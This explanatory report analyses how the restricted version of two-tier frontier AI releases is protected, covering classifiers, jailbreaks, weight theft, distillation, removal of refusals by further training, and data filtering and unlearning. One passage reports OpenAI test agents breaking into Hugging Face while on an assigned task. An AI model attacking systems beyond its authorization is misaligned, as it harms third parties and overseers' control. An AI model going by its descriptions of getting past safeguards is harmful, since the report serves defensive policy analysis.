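# Security of the restricted version in two-tier frontier AI releases

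## What is a two-tier release, and what is there to protect?

In a two-tier release, a developer releases one frontier AI model, or two closely related ones, in two versions. Anyone can use the public version, which has safeguards that block or redirect dangerous requests. Only users the developer has approved, such as security companies and government agencies, can use the stronger version, which either lacks some of those safeguards or is more capable at dangerous tasks. The withheld abilities are whatever the stronger version will do that the public version should not. In the releases of 2026, these are mostly in cybersecurity and biology. The standard example is writing a working exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to break into a system.

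Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, released such a pair on June 9, 2026, with Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, already had what Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls "a similar two-tier system". It vetted security researchers and organizations, and offered those it accepted a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, for hunting bugs, studying malware and reverse-engineering attacks. The idea behind both schemes appeared earlier in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposed "differential access", meaning that developers should shape who gets AI hacking skills so that defenders keep an advantage over attackers. It recommends open access and active promotion for weak capabilities, controlled distribution with identity checks for stronger ones, and denial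 by default for the most dangerous, with exceptions for a select few defenders. A two-tier release applies more than one of these approaches to the same model at once.

The difficulty is keeping both the stronger version and its capabilities restricted to approved users. Releasing a public version could make this easier or harder, and explaining why requires a few terms.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. The frontier models in this report are large language models, which take in text and often images and produce text, including computer code. They increasingly work as agents, which are given a goal and some software tools and work for hours or days with little supervision. Their hacking ability comes largely from the same skills that make them useful. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced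 the first Mythos model, its cyber capabilities result from strong coding and reasoning skills. A developer therefore cannot easily sell a model with these skills without also building one that can hack.

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model on their own machines without the developer's safeguards, and can train it further to remove any remaining tendency to refuse requests. Some developers publish the weights of their models. Anyone can download these open-weight models, and nobody can recall the copies afterward.

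Anthropic and OpenAI offer their strongest models through hosted access. The user sends a request to machines run by the developer or a cloud company and receives only the answer. Amazon's cloud business, for example, began serving Claude Mythos Preview to approved customers on the day it was announced (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). Hosted access lets the developer monitor traffic, filter it and close individual accounts. The developer can also cut off every user, as Anthropic temporarily did for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 on a government order.

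The main filter is the classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests and answers and stops the dangerous ones. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 describes classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the launch, adds one for work on building rival frontier models. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice. This is called a fallback. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, so they also flag some harmless requests, but it said they trigger in under 5% of sessions.

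The classifiers sit outside the model and don't change its abilities, so people have a reason to look for ways past them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak extracts some kinds of answer in particular circumstances, while a universal one works across a whole class of harmful requests for anyone who learns of it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, that someone probably would eventually, and that it suspected no developer could currently prevent jailbreaks altogether. The company says it aims to keep them narrow or expensive, and to detect and shut down the ones that succeed.

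In distillation, one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher, and gains some of its skill. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from the industry body of the large developers, reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for hostile uses and warns that it can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. Distillation requires no break-in or access to the teacher's weights, only a large enough set of outputs, which can be collected from a public version.

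### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's 2026 releases show how the two-tier arrangement developed. On April 7 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a program that gave the model only to defenders. Anthropic named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It released no public version. Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and that it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

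An Anthropic test gives an idea of the jump in capability behind that decision. Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Simon Willison, an independent developer, quoted those figures on the day of the announcement. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he found the risks credible and the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

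On June 2, Anthropic then extended access to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic said in the same post that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built yet.

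One week later, Anthropic judged its safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5 to everyone, through its developer service and its subscriptions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out that the company had gone from calling existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. Counting from the June 2 post, the change took seven days. That post may have been behind the engineering work. Either way, the case for the release rests on how well the safeguards perform and gets little support from the company's earlier statements.

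Mythos 5 went on the same day to the organizations that already had Mythos Preview. According to the Anthropic system card, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying weights, so they are two configurations of a single model. Anthropic also planned a configuration for a small number of biology researchers, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. "The stronger version" can therefore mean different configurations for different approved users.

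In August Anthropic added a way to use Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest situation, because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward harm. Business customers could therefore have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they could not ask the model for an exploit. Security companies were to build Mythos 5 into their own products, also without giving users direct access.

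The line between the versions also moved. According to Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 models, the later Fable 5.1 update lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks the riskier work that Fable 5 blocked. So some of what Anthropic had withheld in June was generally available by autumn. Vetted organizations can apply for fewer restrictions through Anthropic's trusted access program for security work. On October 6, Anthropic reorganized this program into three tiers and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

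The current pair dates from November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes a single model underlying both. Fable 5.2 is open to all users. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programs. Flagged requests still fall back to another model, but the substitute now depends on the subject. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, for most applications flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5.

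### Four things that can be lost

Talk of a model "leaking" runs together four losses that differ in how they happen and in how long they last.

The weights would be the most serious thing to lose. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a thief who copies one model has copied both. The classifiers stay on Anthropic's machines, so the thief can run the model without them, and nothing Anthropic does afterwards can affect the stolen copy.

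Unrestricted use of the hosted model is a smaller loss, because an outsider gets the stronger version's behavior without taking the model itself. The outsider may jailbreak the public version or reach the stronger one through a partner's or contractor's access, as unauthorized users did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Once the developer notices, it can end this by closing the account or retraining the classifier. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of all traffic on Mythos-class models so that it would have records to search. Any exploit the intruder has already taken remains usable, so the speed of detection matters a good deal.

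Another developer's model can also gain the withheld abilities, either through distillation or through that developer's own research, which involves no leak. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. The origin of the attacker's model makes no difference to the victim of a cyberattack, but it matters when judging a two-tier release, because only the part of a rival's progress that came from the public version's answers counts against releasing that version.

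The partners' findings also need protection. By early June the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic named verifying, disclosing and patching them as the new bottleneck. A stolen list of unpatched flaws in widely used software is dangerous even if the thief has no AI. For unpatched flaws it had found itself, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing anything now.

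This last loss is unusual because it shrinks with time. Each patch, once users install it, makes one entry on the list worthless. But installation is slow. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses an industry figure of about 63 days as the average time to remediate a flaw in the software sector. It also notes that a published patch helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what was fixed.

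| What is lost | How it happens | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | An outsider steals them, or an insider copies them | No. The holder can run and alter the model indefinitely |
| Unrestricted use of the hosted model | A jailbreak of the public version, or misuse of a partner's access to the stronger one | Yes, for future use: the developer can revoke access or repair the safeguard. What the user already obtained stays out |
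| The withheld abilities, reproduced in another model | Distillation from the model's answers, or a rival's own research | No. The developer has no control over a trained rival |
| Partners' results, such as unpatched flaws | A breach or leak at a partner or one of its contractors | In part. Patches make the flaws useless once users install them, but attacks made before then stand |

### Protection or exposure?

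There are two opposed hypotheses about how the public version affects these risks. The hopeful one is that it protects the stronger version by meeting ordinary demand. Between April and June, organizations could use a Mythos-class model only by getting onto Anthropic's list, and Axios reported that they spent those two months lobbying for a place. Each organization on the list adds employees, contractors and passwords to secure. Since Fable 5 went on sale, a company that only wants a better coding model has not needed a place. Anthropic's early data are consistent with this hypothesis. More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions the public version performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

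That figure is weaker support than it looks, because it describes Fable 5's users, most of whom presumably never thought of hacking anything. The organizations that Axios describes as scrambling for access were security vendors, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, and the classifiers redirect the kind of work they do every day. Overcautious classifiers could increase demand for Mythos, since a defender whose harmless requests keep going to Opus 4.8 has a good reason to apply for it. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities, and it kept expanding the approved group after June, as it had said it would. So if the public version reduces demand for the stronger one, it does so among programmers, analysts and the like, and hardly at all among defenders or criminals who want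 exploits.

On the other hypothesis, the public version exposes the stronger one because it lets millions of people interact with the same model. Three days after launch, Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Mythos Preview had gone to about 200 vetted organizations. Some of Fable 5's users will spend weeks on jailbreaks, and some will collect answers in bulk to train a rival model. A fully successful jailbreak would give the user the stronger version's abilities, since both versions use the same weights.

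Public access directly increases the risk of only two of the four losses, though, which are unrestricted use through jailbreaks and reproduction through distillation. It doesn't give anyone a copy of the weights or access to a partner's list of flaws. It may not even add many places from which to steal the weights, because partners could already reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own service and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the same companies that now offer Fable 5.2. Serving so many more customers must take more machines, however. Some of the public use also helps the developer. Anthropic says it uses the retained traffic to defend against new jailbreaks and reduce false alarms, and 200 well-behaved partners would supply little material for that.

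Whether a given leak counts against the two-tier release depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. It had three alternatives.

Instead of a two-tier release, a developer could release the model only to partners, as Anthropic did from April to June. This prevents jailbreaks by the general public and removes most opportunities for distillation, but the model could still be misused or distilled through the partners. Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped coin the term "differential access", value the time this restriction gives defenders in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026). They also list its drawbacks: people get useful technology later, outsiders cannot easily check the developer's claims, and access is sharply divided between those who have the model and those who do not.

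Full release means giving everyone the model without the special safeguards. There is no stronger version left to protect, and attackers have the model's abilities from the first day. Even a public version with imperfect safeguards is better than this, provided that the safeguards stop or slow some attackers.

The developer could also release nothing, but outsiders or insiders could still steal the weights. *Asymmetry by Design* warns of an "offensive overhang" in that case, in which attackers obtain similar capabilities from open models, theft or their own research while defenders go without.

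Landolt and colleagues quantify a similar set of choices using a game in which a developer moves first and decides when defenders and attackers get a new model. The developer can give the model to everybody at once, give it to defenders some weeks early, or keep it from both. A defender and an attacker then race over each software flaw in rounds of one week. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, while the defender has to find it and then write, test and ship a patch. If a step succeeds with probability κ in a given week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average, and the expected length of the whole race is the sum of these averages.

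Their estimates for Mythos Preview show why giving attackers and defenders the same model does not help the defenders. An attacker with the model finds a flaw with probability 0.31 a week and writes the exploit with probability 0.26 a week, so the attack takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. A defender with the same model needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 weeks for the first three steps and one more week to ship the patch, about 10.2 weeks in total, and users must then install it. If the attacker has only the older Opus 4.6, with probabilities of 0.22 and 0.14, the exploit takes about 11.7 weeks and the defender ships first. Over the full game, the frequency of attacks was 0.26 with early release to defenders and 0.34 with release to everyone. The probabilities are rough, because five simulated experts, all running on one language model, estimated them from benchmark results. The argument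 that defenders gain from the gap between the two sides' models, and gain little or nothing when both improve together, does not depend on the exact values.

The game does not include a public version with safeguards, but that option would work much like early release to defenders as long as the safeguards hold. While Fable 5's classifiers work, an attacker's requests go to Opus 4.8, so the attacker stays a model behind. The developer can still sell the model for everything else, which avoids most of the game's cost of delaying release. A universal jailbreak would let the attacker catch up until the developer fixed it. If the attacker has the weights, or a rival model trained to the same level, defenders do not regain their lead until they get something better.

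## Does it matter whether both versions are the same model?

A jailbreak or theft gives an attacker only the abilities the model already has, so the harm from either depends on how the developer made the public version safer. The developer may have put filters around the model, trained it to refuse, or kept dangerous abilities out of it. Filters and refusal training leave those abilities in the weights, where an attacker may still reach them.

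Two-tier releases have four main designs. Anthropic runs Fable and Mythos from one set of weights and switches the classifiers on or off. OpenAI trains its public model further until it stops refusing, and gives that version only to approved users. A developer can also give the public a separate, weaker model, or one trained without the dangerous material.

### One set of weights, with the classifiers on or off

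Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with cyber classifiers added, so every machine that serves Fable to subscribers holds Mythos's full weights. Those weights need the same protection whichever version is being served. A full jailbreak of Fable also exposes Mythos's abilities.

According to Anthropic's early usage figures, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback, and in those sessions the two versions were effectively alike for customers. In the remaining sessions, the versions differ only when a classifier flags something.

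A rival that trains a model on Fable's answers is training on a Mythos-class model's answers, except on subjects the classifiers flag, where the answers come from Opus 4.8. But hacking skill comes largely from coding skill, so if the rival copies only the coding answers, its model probably still gains some hacking skill.

This design is cheap to build because one training run covers both versions. Anthropic charges the same for each, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Much of the burden falls on ordinary users, whose harmless requests can set off false alarms. At launch, Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, and many of those must have been harmless.

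OpenAI uses the same design for part of Daybreak, its program for security workers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. The lower one, Daybreak Blue, gives approved defenders the general-purpose model, which in August was GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level filters that screen the public's requests.

The newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra also have safeguards that OpenAI can switch off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested both models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Both solved its hardest cyber range, a practice network that had gone through a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. The weights behind OpenAI's public service therefore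 contain this level of ability, and the safeguards keep the public from using it.

### A stronger version trained to stop refusing

Even without its filters, GPT-5.6 Sol declines some requests from security testers because OpenAI trained it to. For approved users who need more, OpenAI makes a separate model by training this one further.

OpenAI released the first of these models, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April and GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. In one example from the post, the public GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw in a web framework and offered a defensive alternative. The same model with trusted access wrote the exploit but declined to run it against a live target.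 GPT-5.5-Cyber built a workflow to attack the live target, after testing it on a vulnerable server of its own.

In June, OpenAI also began making the restricted model more capable. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. The 3.8-point gap is small for a model open only to vetted users.

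GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August for the upper level, Daybreak Red. OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with them off, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. So on these requests Sol's filters made almost no difference, and nearly all the protection came from its trained refusals.

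This is an obstacle for jailbreakers, who must still overcome the model's refusals after defeating the filters. But the 95% figure measures willingness, and the two models differ much less in skill. Of four other tests that OpenAI ran, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on two. One was turning known flaws into working exploits, and the other was finding new flaws and judging their severity. Sol did better on the remaining two. One required vulnerability reports, and OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points because its reports were shorter and less detailed. The other was a harder exploitation task on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Sol led within the standard limit of 300 turns, and the gap narrowed at 600.

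Anyone who stole the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have most of what GPT-5.6-Cyber can do, and with suitable training data and some expertise could train away the refusals, as OpenAI did. OpenAI has not said how much further training its conversion took, so the cost is hard to estimate, but it must be small compared with the cost of building a frontier model, because the training starts from a finished one.

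The pattern has continued with the GPT-6 models. When GPT-6 Astra appeared in September, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI would reserve its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Astra was also the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, the top rating, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems. The general-purpose model reached this rating two months before its specialized version existed.

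That version, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on November 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (2026) calls it "a major leap in security research", and the company says it beats Astra on most cyber tasks. But *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that Irregular, an outside security lab, found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. If Irregular is right, most of the dangerous skill is again in the public model.

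A rival that trains on the public model's answers gets less direct help with hacking, because refusals contain no exploits to learn from. It still gets coding answers that reflect the model's full ability, as it would from Fable.

This design takes more work than switching classifiers off, because each new public model needs another round of training and safety testing before approved users get their version. OpenAI has done this four times in 2026. GPT-6 Cyber arrived nine weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and it is still a version of Astra although the general-purpose line is now at GPT-6.2. Training for one kind of work can also make a model worse at another, as the August tests showed.

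The extra round does give the developer a chance to add restraints. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher has authorized, and tested it by surrounding a hard assignment with easy targets that were off limits. Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked an off-limits target in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. This restraint doesn't stop a thief, who can train it away, but it makes an approved user's copy safer to run.

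### A separate, weaker public model

Between April and June 2026, Anthropic kept its strongest model from the public and went on selling weaker ones. One of these, Opus 4.6, has no safeguards that block cyber requests, according to Anthropic, so an attacker hardly needed a jailbreak. But as the Firefox test showed, Opus 4.6 could almost never turn a flaw into a working exploit, so even full use of it gave an attacker almost none of the ability that Anthropic was withholding.

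The same limit applies to theft and distillation, whether or not a classifier works. Anyone who steals the public weights gets only the weaker model, and anyone who trains a model on its answers is using weaker answers on every subject, including coding. The developer can also concentrate its tightest security on the stronger model, because far fewer machines need to run it.

The drawback is that the public loses everything the better model can do, even though only a small part of it is dangerous. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to make a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines in one day, a job Stripe estimated would take a whole team over two months. Under this design, only organizations on the approved list could use a model this capable. The developer also loses sales, and the pressure to get onto the list rises.

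Using a different model for the public version doesn't always require a second training run. Anthropic already had Opus and kept selling it. A developer that wants a new public model, somewhat weaker than its best but stronger than its last, does have to train one, and has to judge in advance what level of capability would be too high for public release.

Some releases use this design only temporarily. Riley notes that Google gave vetted defenders access first when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to organizations in its Daybreak program some days before paying ChatGPT customers. Early access gives defenders a head start, but it does not by itself create two versions, and after general release the protection depends on one of the other designs. Google's arrangement favors similar users to the other arrangements, but it gives them earlier access rather than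 a model with its safeguards lifted.

### A public model without the dangerous knowledge

Ideally, the public version would lack the withheld abilities and match the stronger version at everything else. The best recent test of this on a large model comes from Moonshot, a Beijing company that publishes its models' weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a single open-weight model, but it compared builds trained with and without security material, which are the two versions this design calls for.

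Moonshot noticed that its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training went on. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this skill to security-related text in the mid-training data, which is used late in basic training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that follows, where the model is rewarded for completing tasks successfully. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

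Moonshot then tested the effect. An agent received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a compiled copy and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to use the flaw to run code of its choice on the target, with the usual defenses switched on. The build trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

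The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it reversed only about a sixth of the full build's improvement over K3 (fewer than 10 of about 57 points). The rest of the improvement evidently came from the general training that Moonshot kept.

Moonshot's modest aim was that its open weights would not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company. The removal did some good by that standard. Moonshot scored DeepSeek's rival open-weight model V4.1-Flash at 85.7% on the same test, so the full build would have set a new high among these open models and the released one did not.

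K3.1 Pro's developer deliberately reduced the hacking skill of the version it released for anyone to download, but this did not keep Mythos-level hacking from the public. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that, on three new cyber ranges with tougher defenses, the released model did about as well as the stronger version that Anthropic had restricted to approved users in June. Neither model completed the hardest range.

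There are two plausible reasons why the removal achieved so little. First, K3.1 Pro builds on K3, and the removal covered only the later stages of training, so whatever K3 had already learned about security presumably stayed. Second, writing exploits mostly takes ordinary programming skill, applied to a particular target. In Moonshot's test, the agent had the code and a hint, so it needed few facts that a filter could have removed.

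Filtering the training data from the beginning can work better, at least for factual knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. A keyword list picked out suspicious documents, and a trained classifier then judged them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. To simulate an attacker who has the weights, the researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks.

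The models in that experiment are tiny by 2026 standards. The filtered models could also use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. This weakness matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent with a search tool can look up much of what a filter removed.

Dangerous ability in biology also doesn't always depend on knowing specific facts. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies that could also help in designing dangerous viruses. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for the task, but they outperformed specialized protein models by using general biological reasoning. Filtering out documents about weapons would probably leave much of that ability intact.

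A developer that has already trained its strongest model may prefer to remove an ability afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. The usual methods mostly hide the ability instead of removing it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that a few steps of further training restore the ability, even when the unlearned model was trained to imitate a model that never saw the unwanted material. Ordinary unlearning is therefore not much better than training the model to refuse if an attacker has the weights.

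The proposed remedy is to train a new student model on the unlearned model's outputs, so that it learns the behavior in those outputs but not the hidden ability. A variant that takes less computing starts the student as a copy of the unlearned model with random noise added to its weights. Adding more noise makes the removal more durable but increases the computing needed for retraining. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% of the computing and requiring labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

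These models were also small, and the main tests used skills that are easy to separate, such as losing Korean while keeping English. Nobody has separated fixing a bug from exploiting it as cleanly. Still, 60 to 80% is a useful guide to what a durable removal might cost a developer that wants both versions. Filtering data costs little, but the approved users' version has to learn from the material that the filter removed, so the developer needs a second training run, which is very expensive for a frontier model.

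### What an attacker gains under each design

| Design | From a jailbreak of the public version | From stealing the public version's weights | From training on its answers | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights, classifiers on or off (Fable and Mythos, Daybreak Blue) | Up to everything the stronger version can do, until the developer repairs the safeguard | The stronger version itself | Full-strength answers on permitted subjects; on flagged ones, a weaker model's answers or a refusal | False alarms, and the tightest security for every copy of the public weights |
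| Stronger version made by further training (OpenAI's Cyber models) | Most of the skill, if the attacker defeats both the filters and the trained refusals | Most of the skill, after further training to remove the refusals | Full-strength answers on permitted subjects, refusals on the rest | Another round of training and testing for each model, delay, lower scores on some tasks |
| Separate, weaker public model (Anthropic, April to June 2026) | Only the weaker model's abilities | Only the weaker model | Weaker answers on every subject | The public goes without the better model's harmless uses; sometimes a second training run |
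| Public model without the dangerous knowledge (as in Kimi K3.1 Pro) | What the removal left, which for hacking was most of it | The same, plus whatever further training restores | Full-strength answers elsewhere, fewer examples of the removed ability | Up to a second training run, and less help with legitimate security or biology work |

Much of the table depends on how early in training the two versions split. Fable and Mythos never split. OpenAI's cyber models split off from a finished public model that already has nearly all the skill. Moonshot's two builds split late in training and ended up less than 10 points apart. Only splitting at the very start, or using a different model altogether, has kept most of a dangerous ability out of the public weights, and those options either take much more computing or withhold more from the public.

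A developer can offer one model with different levels of safeguards alongside a separate specialized model. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra to the public with filters, Astra to Daybreak Blue members with looser filters, and GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red members. GPT-6 Cyber is slightly more skilled than Astra, but offering it separately does not make the loss of Astra's weights any less dangerous. Both OpenAI and Anthropic rely on safeguards on the hosted service and security around the weights to keep the withheld abilities from the public.

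## How well do the public version's safeguards hold?

Because Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, only its safeguards keep the public from Mythos's hacking ability. Outside testers attacked those safeguards before launch and found no general way to bypass them, though one team made partial progress toward one in a few days. Three days after launch, a report of a flaw led to a US government order that took both versions offline for almost three weeks.

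### The layers

Anthropic trains both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests. It tested them with harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, and reports in its system card that Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97.09% and Fable 5 to 96.94%. The two versions therefore behave alike on general misuse, such as planning violence, and Fable's extra protection comes from its classifiers.

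The cyber classifier works in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. When the probe flags something, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. Anthropic trained the system on harmful exchanges, imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most, and attacks from its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, which it regards as the main way to abuse the model on a large scale.

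Anthropic ran Fable on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. In the cyber evaluations it published at launch, Anthropic found that blocking kept Fable from making any progress. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those evaluations, so they show only that the classifiers recognize undisguised hacking.

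Anthropic designed the separate classifier for biology and chemistry to cover a very broad range of questions. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons, but it was no longer sure that this was enough against well-resourced groups doing risky research.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 is automatic in Anthropic's own apps. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a block and a stated reason by default, but can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead. Telling users about a flag is fair to honest customers, but it also lets attackers see immediately which attempts failed.

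An attacker using the public version can still get at least as much help as the fallback model, Opus 4.8, provides. In a Firefox test with 250 trials per model and no safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit 88.4% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 8.8% of the time. Anthropic concluded that Fable gives an attacker no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. The classifiers therefore limit the damage from the new model, but they don't make the public service harmless.

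As a last layer, Anthropic later searches the traffic it has retained for patterns of misuse, including attacks spread over many requests. A classifier running during a conversation can miss these attacks because each request may look harmless on its own.

### What the cyber classifier should block

Security work is hard to filter because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. After Fable returned in July, Anthropic published a post sorting cyber requests into four categories.

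Fable's classifiers are meant to stop all prohibited uses, which help attackers far more than defenders. These uses include ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, and attacks on the internet's basic infrastructure.

High-risk dual use covers work such as breaking into a network or developing an exploit, which both authorized professional testers and criminals do. The classifiers can't distinguish between the two groups, so Anthropic blocks this work too until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

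Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other available models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects many of these requests to get through but still blocks a large fraction. Any block on benign use, such as debugging, secure coding or installing patches, is a mistake.

Anthropic wants to let Fable find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can also find, since defenders need to know what to fix, but to stop it from finding those that no other widely available model can. The boundary therefore depends on what competitors have released, and Anthropic has to move it as competitors release better models.

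### The safety margin and false alarms

No classifier separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin, and it made Fable's margin much larger than any earlier model's.

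The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may get an answer that the classifier should have blocked, but the attacker gains little if that answer falls within the margin. Anthropic classes this as a minor jailbreak, less serious than a narrow harmful jailbreak or a universal one.

A larger margin causes many false alarms because attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million sessions involve an attacker. A classifier that catches 99% of those sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will raise 99 correct alarms and 19,998 false ones, so only about one alarm in 200 is real.

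Now suppose that the developer widens the margin until the classifier catches all 100 attackers, and that it then flags 4% of harmless sessions. The developer has stopped one more attacker at the price of 19,998 more false alarms. That may be worth it if the attacker was about to shut down a hospital. (The numbers are invented, but both settings are compatible with Anthropic's statement that its safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions.)

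For the same reason, a single flag is weak evidence against a user, so Anthropic could hardly close an account over one. The fallback makes the false alarms more bearable, since the 20,000 harmless users get a decent answer from an older model instead of a refusal.

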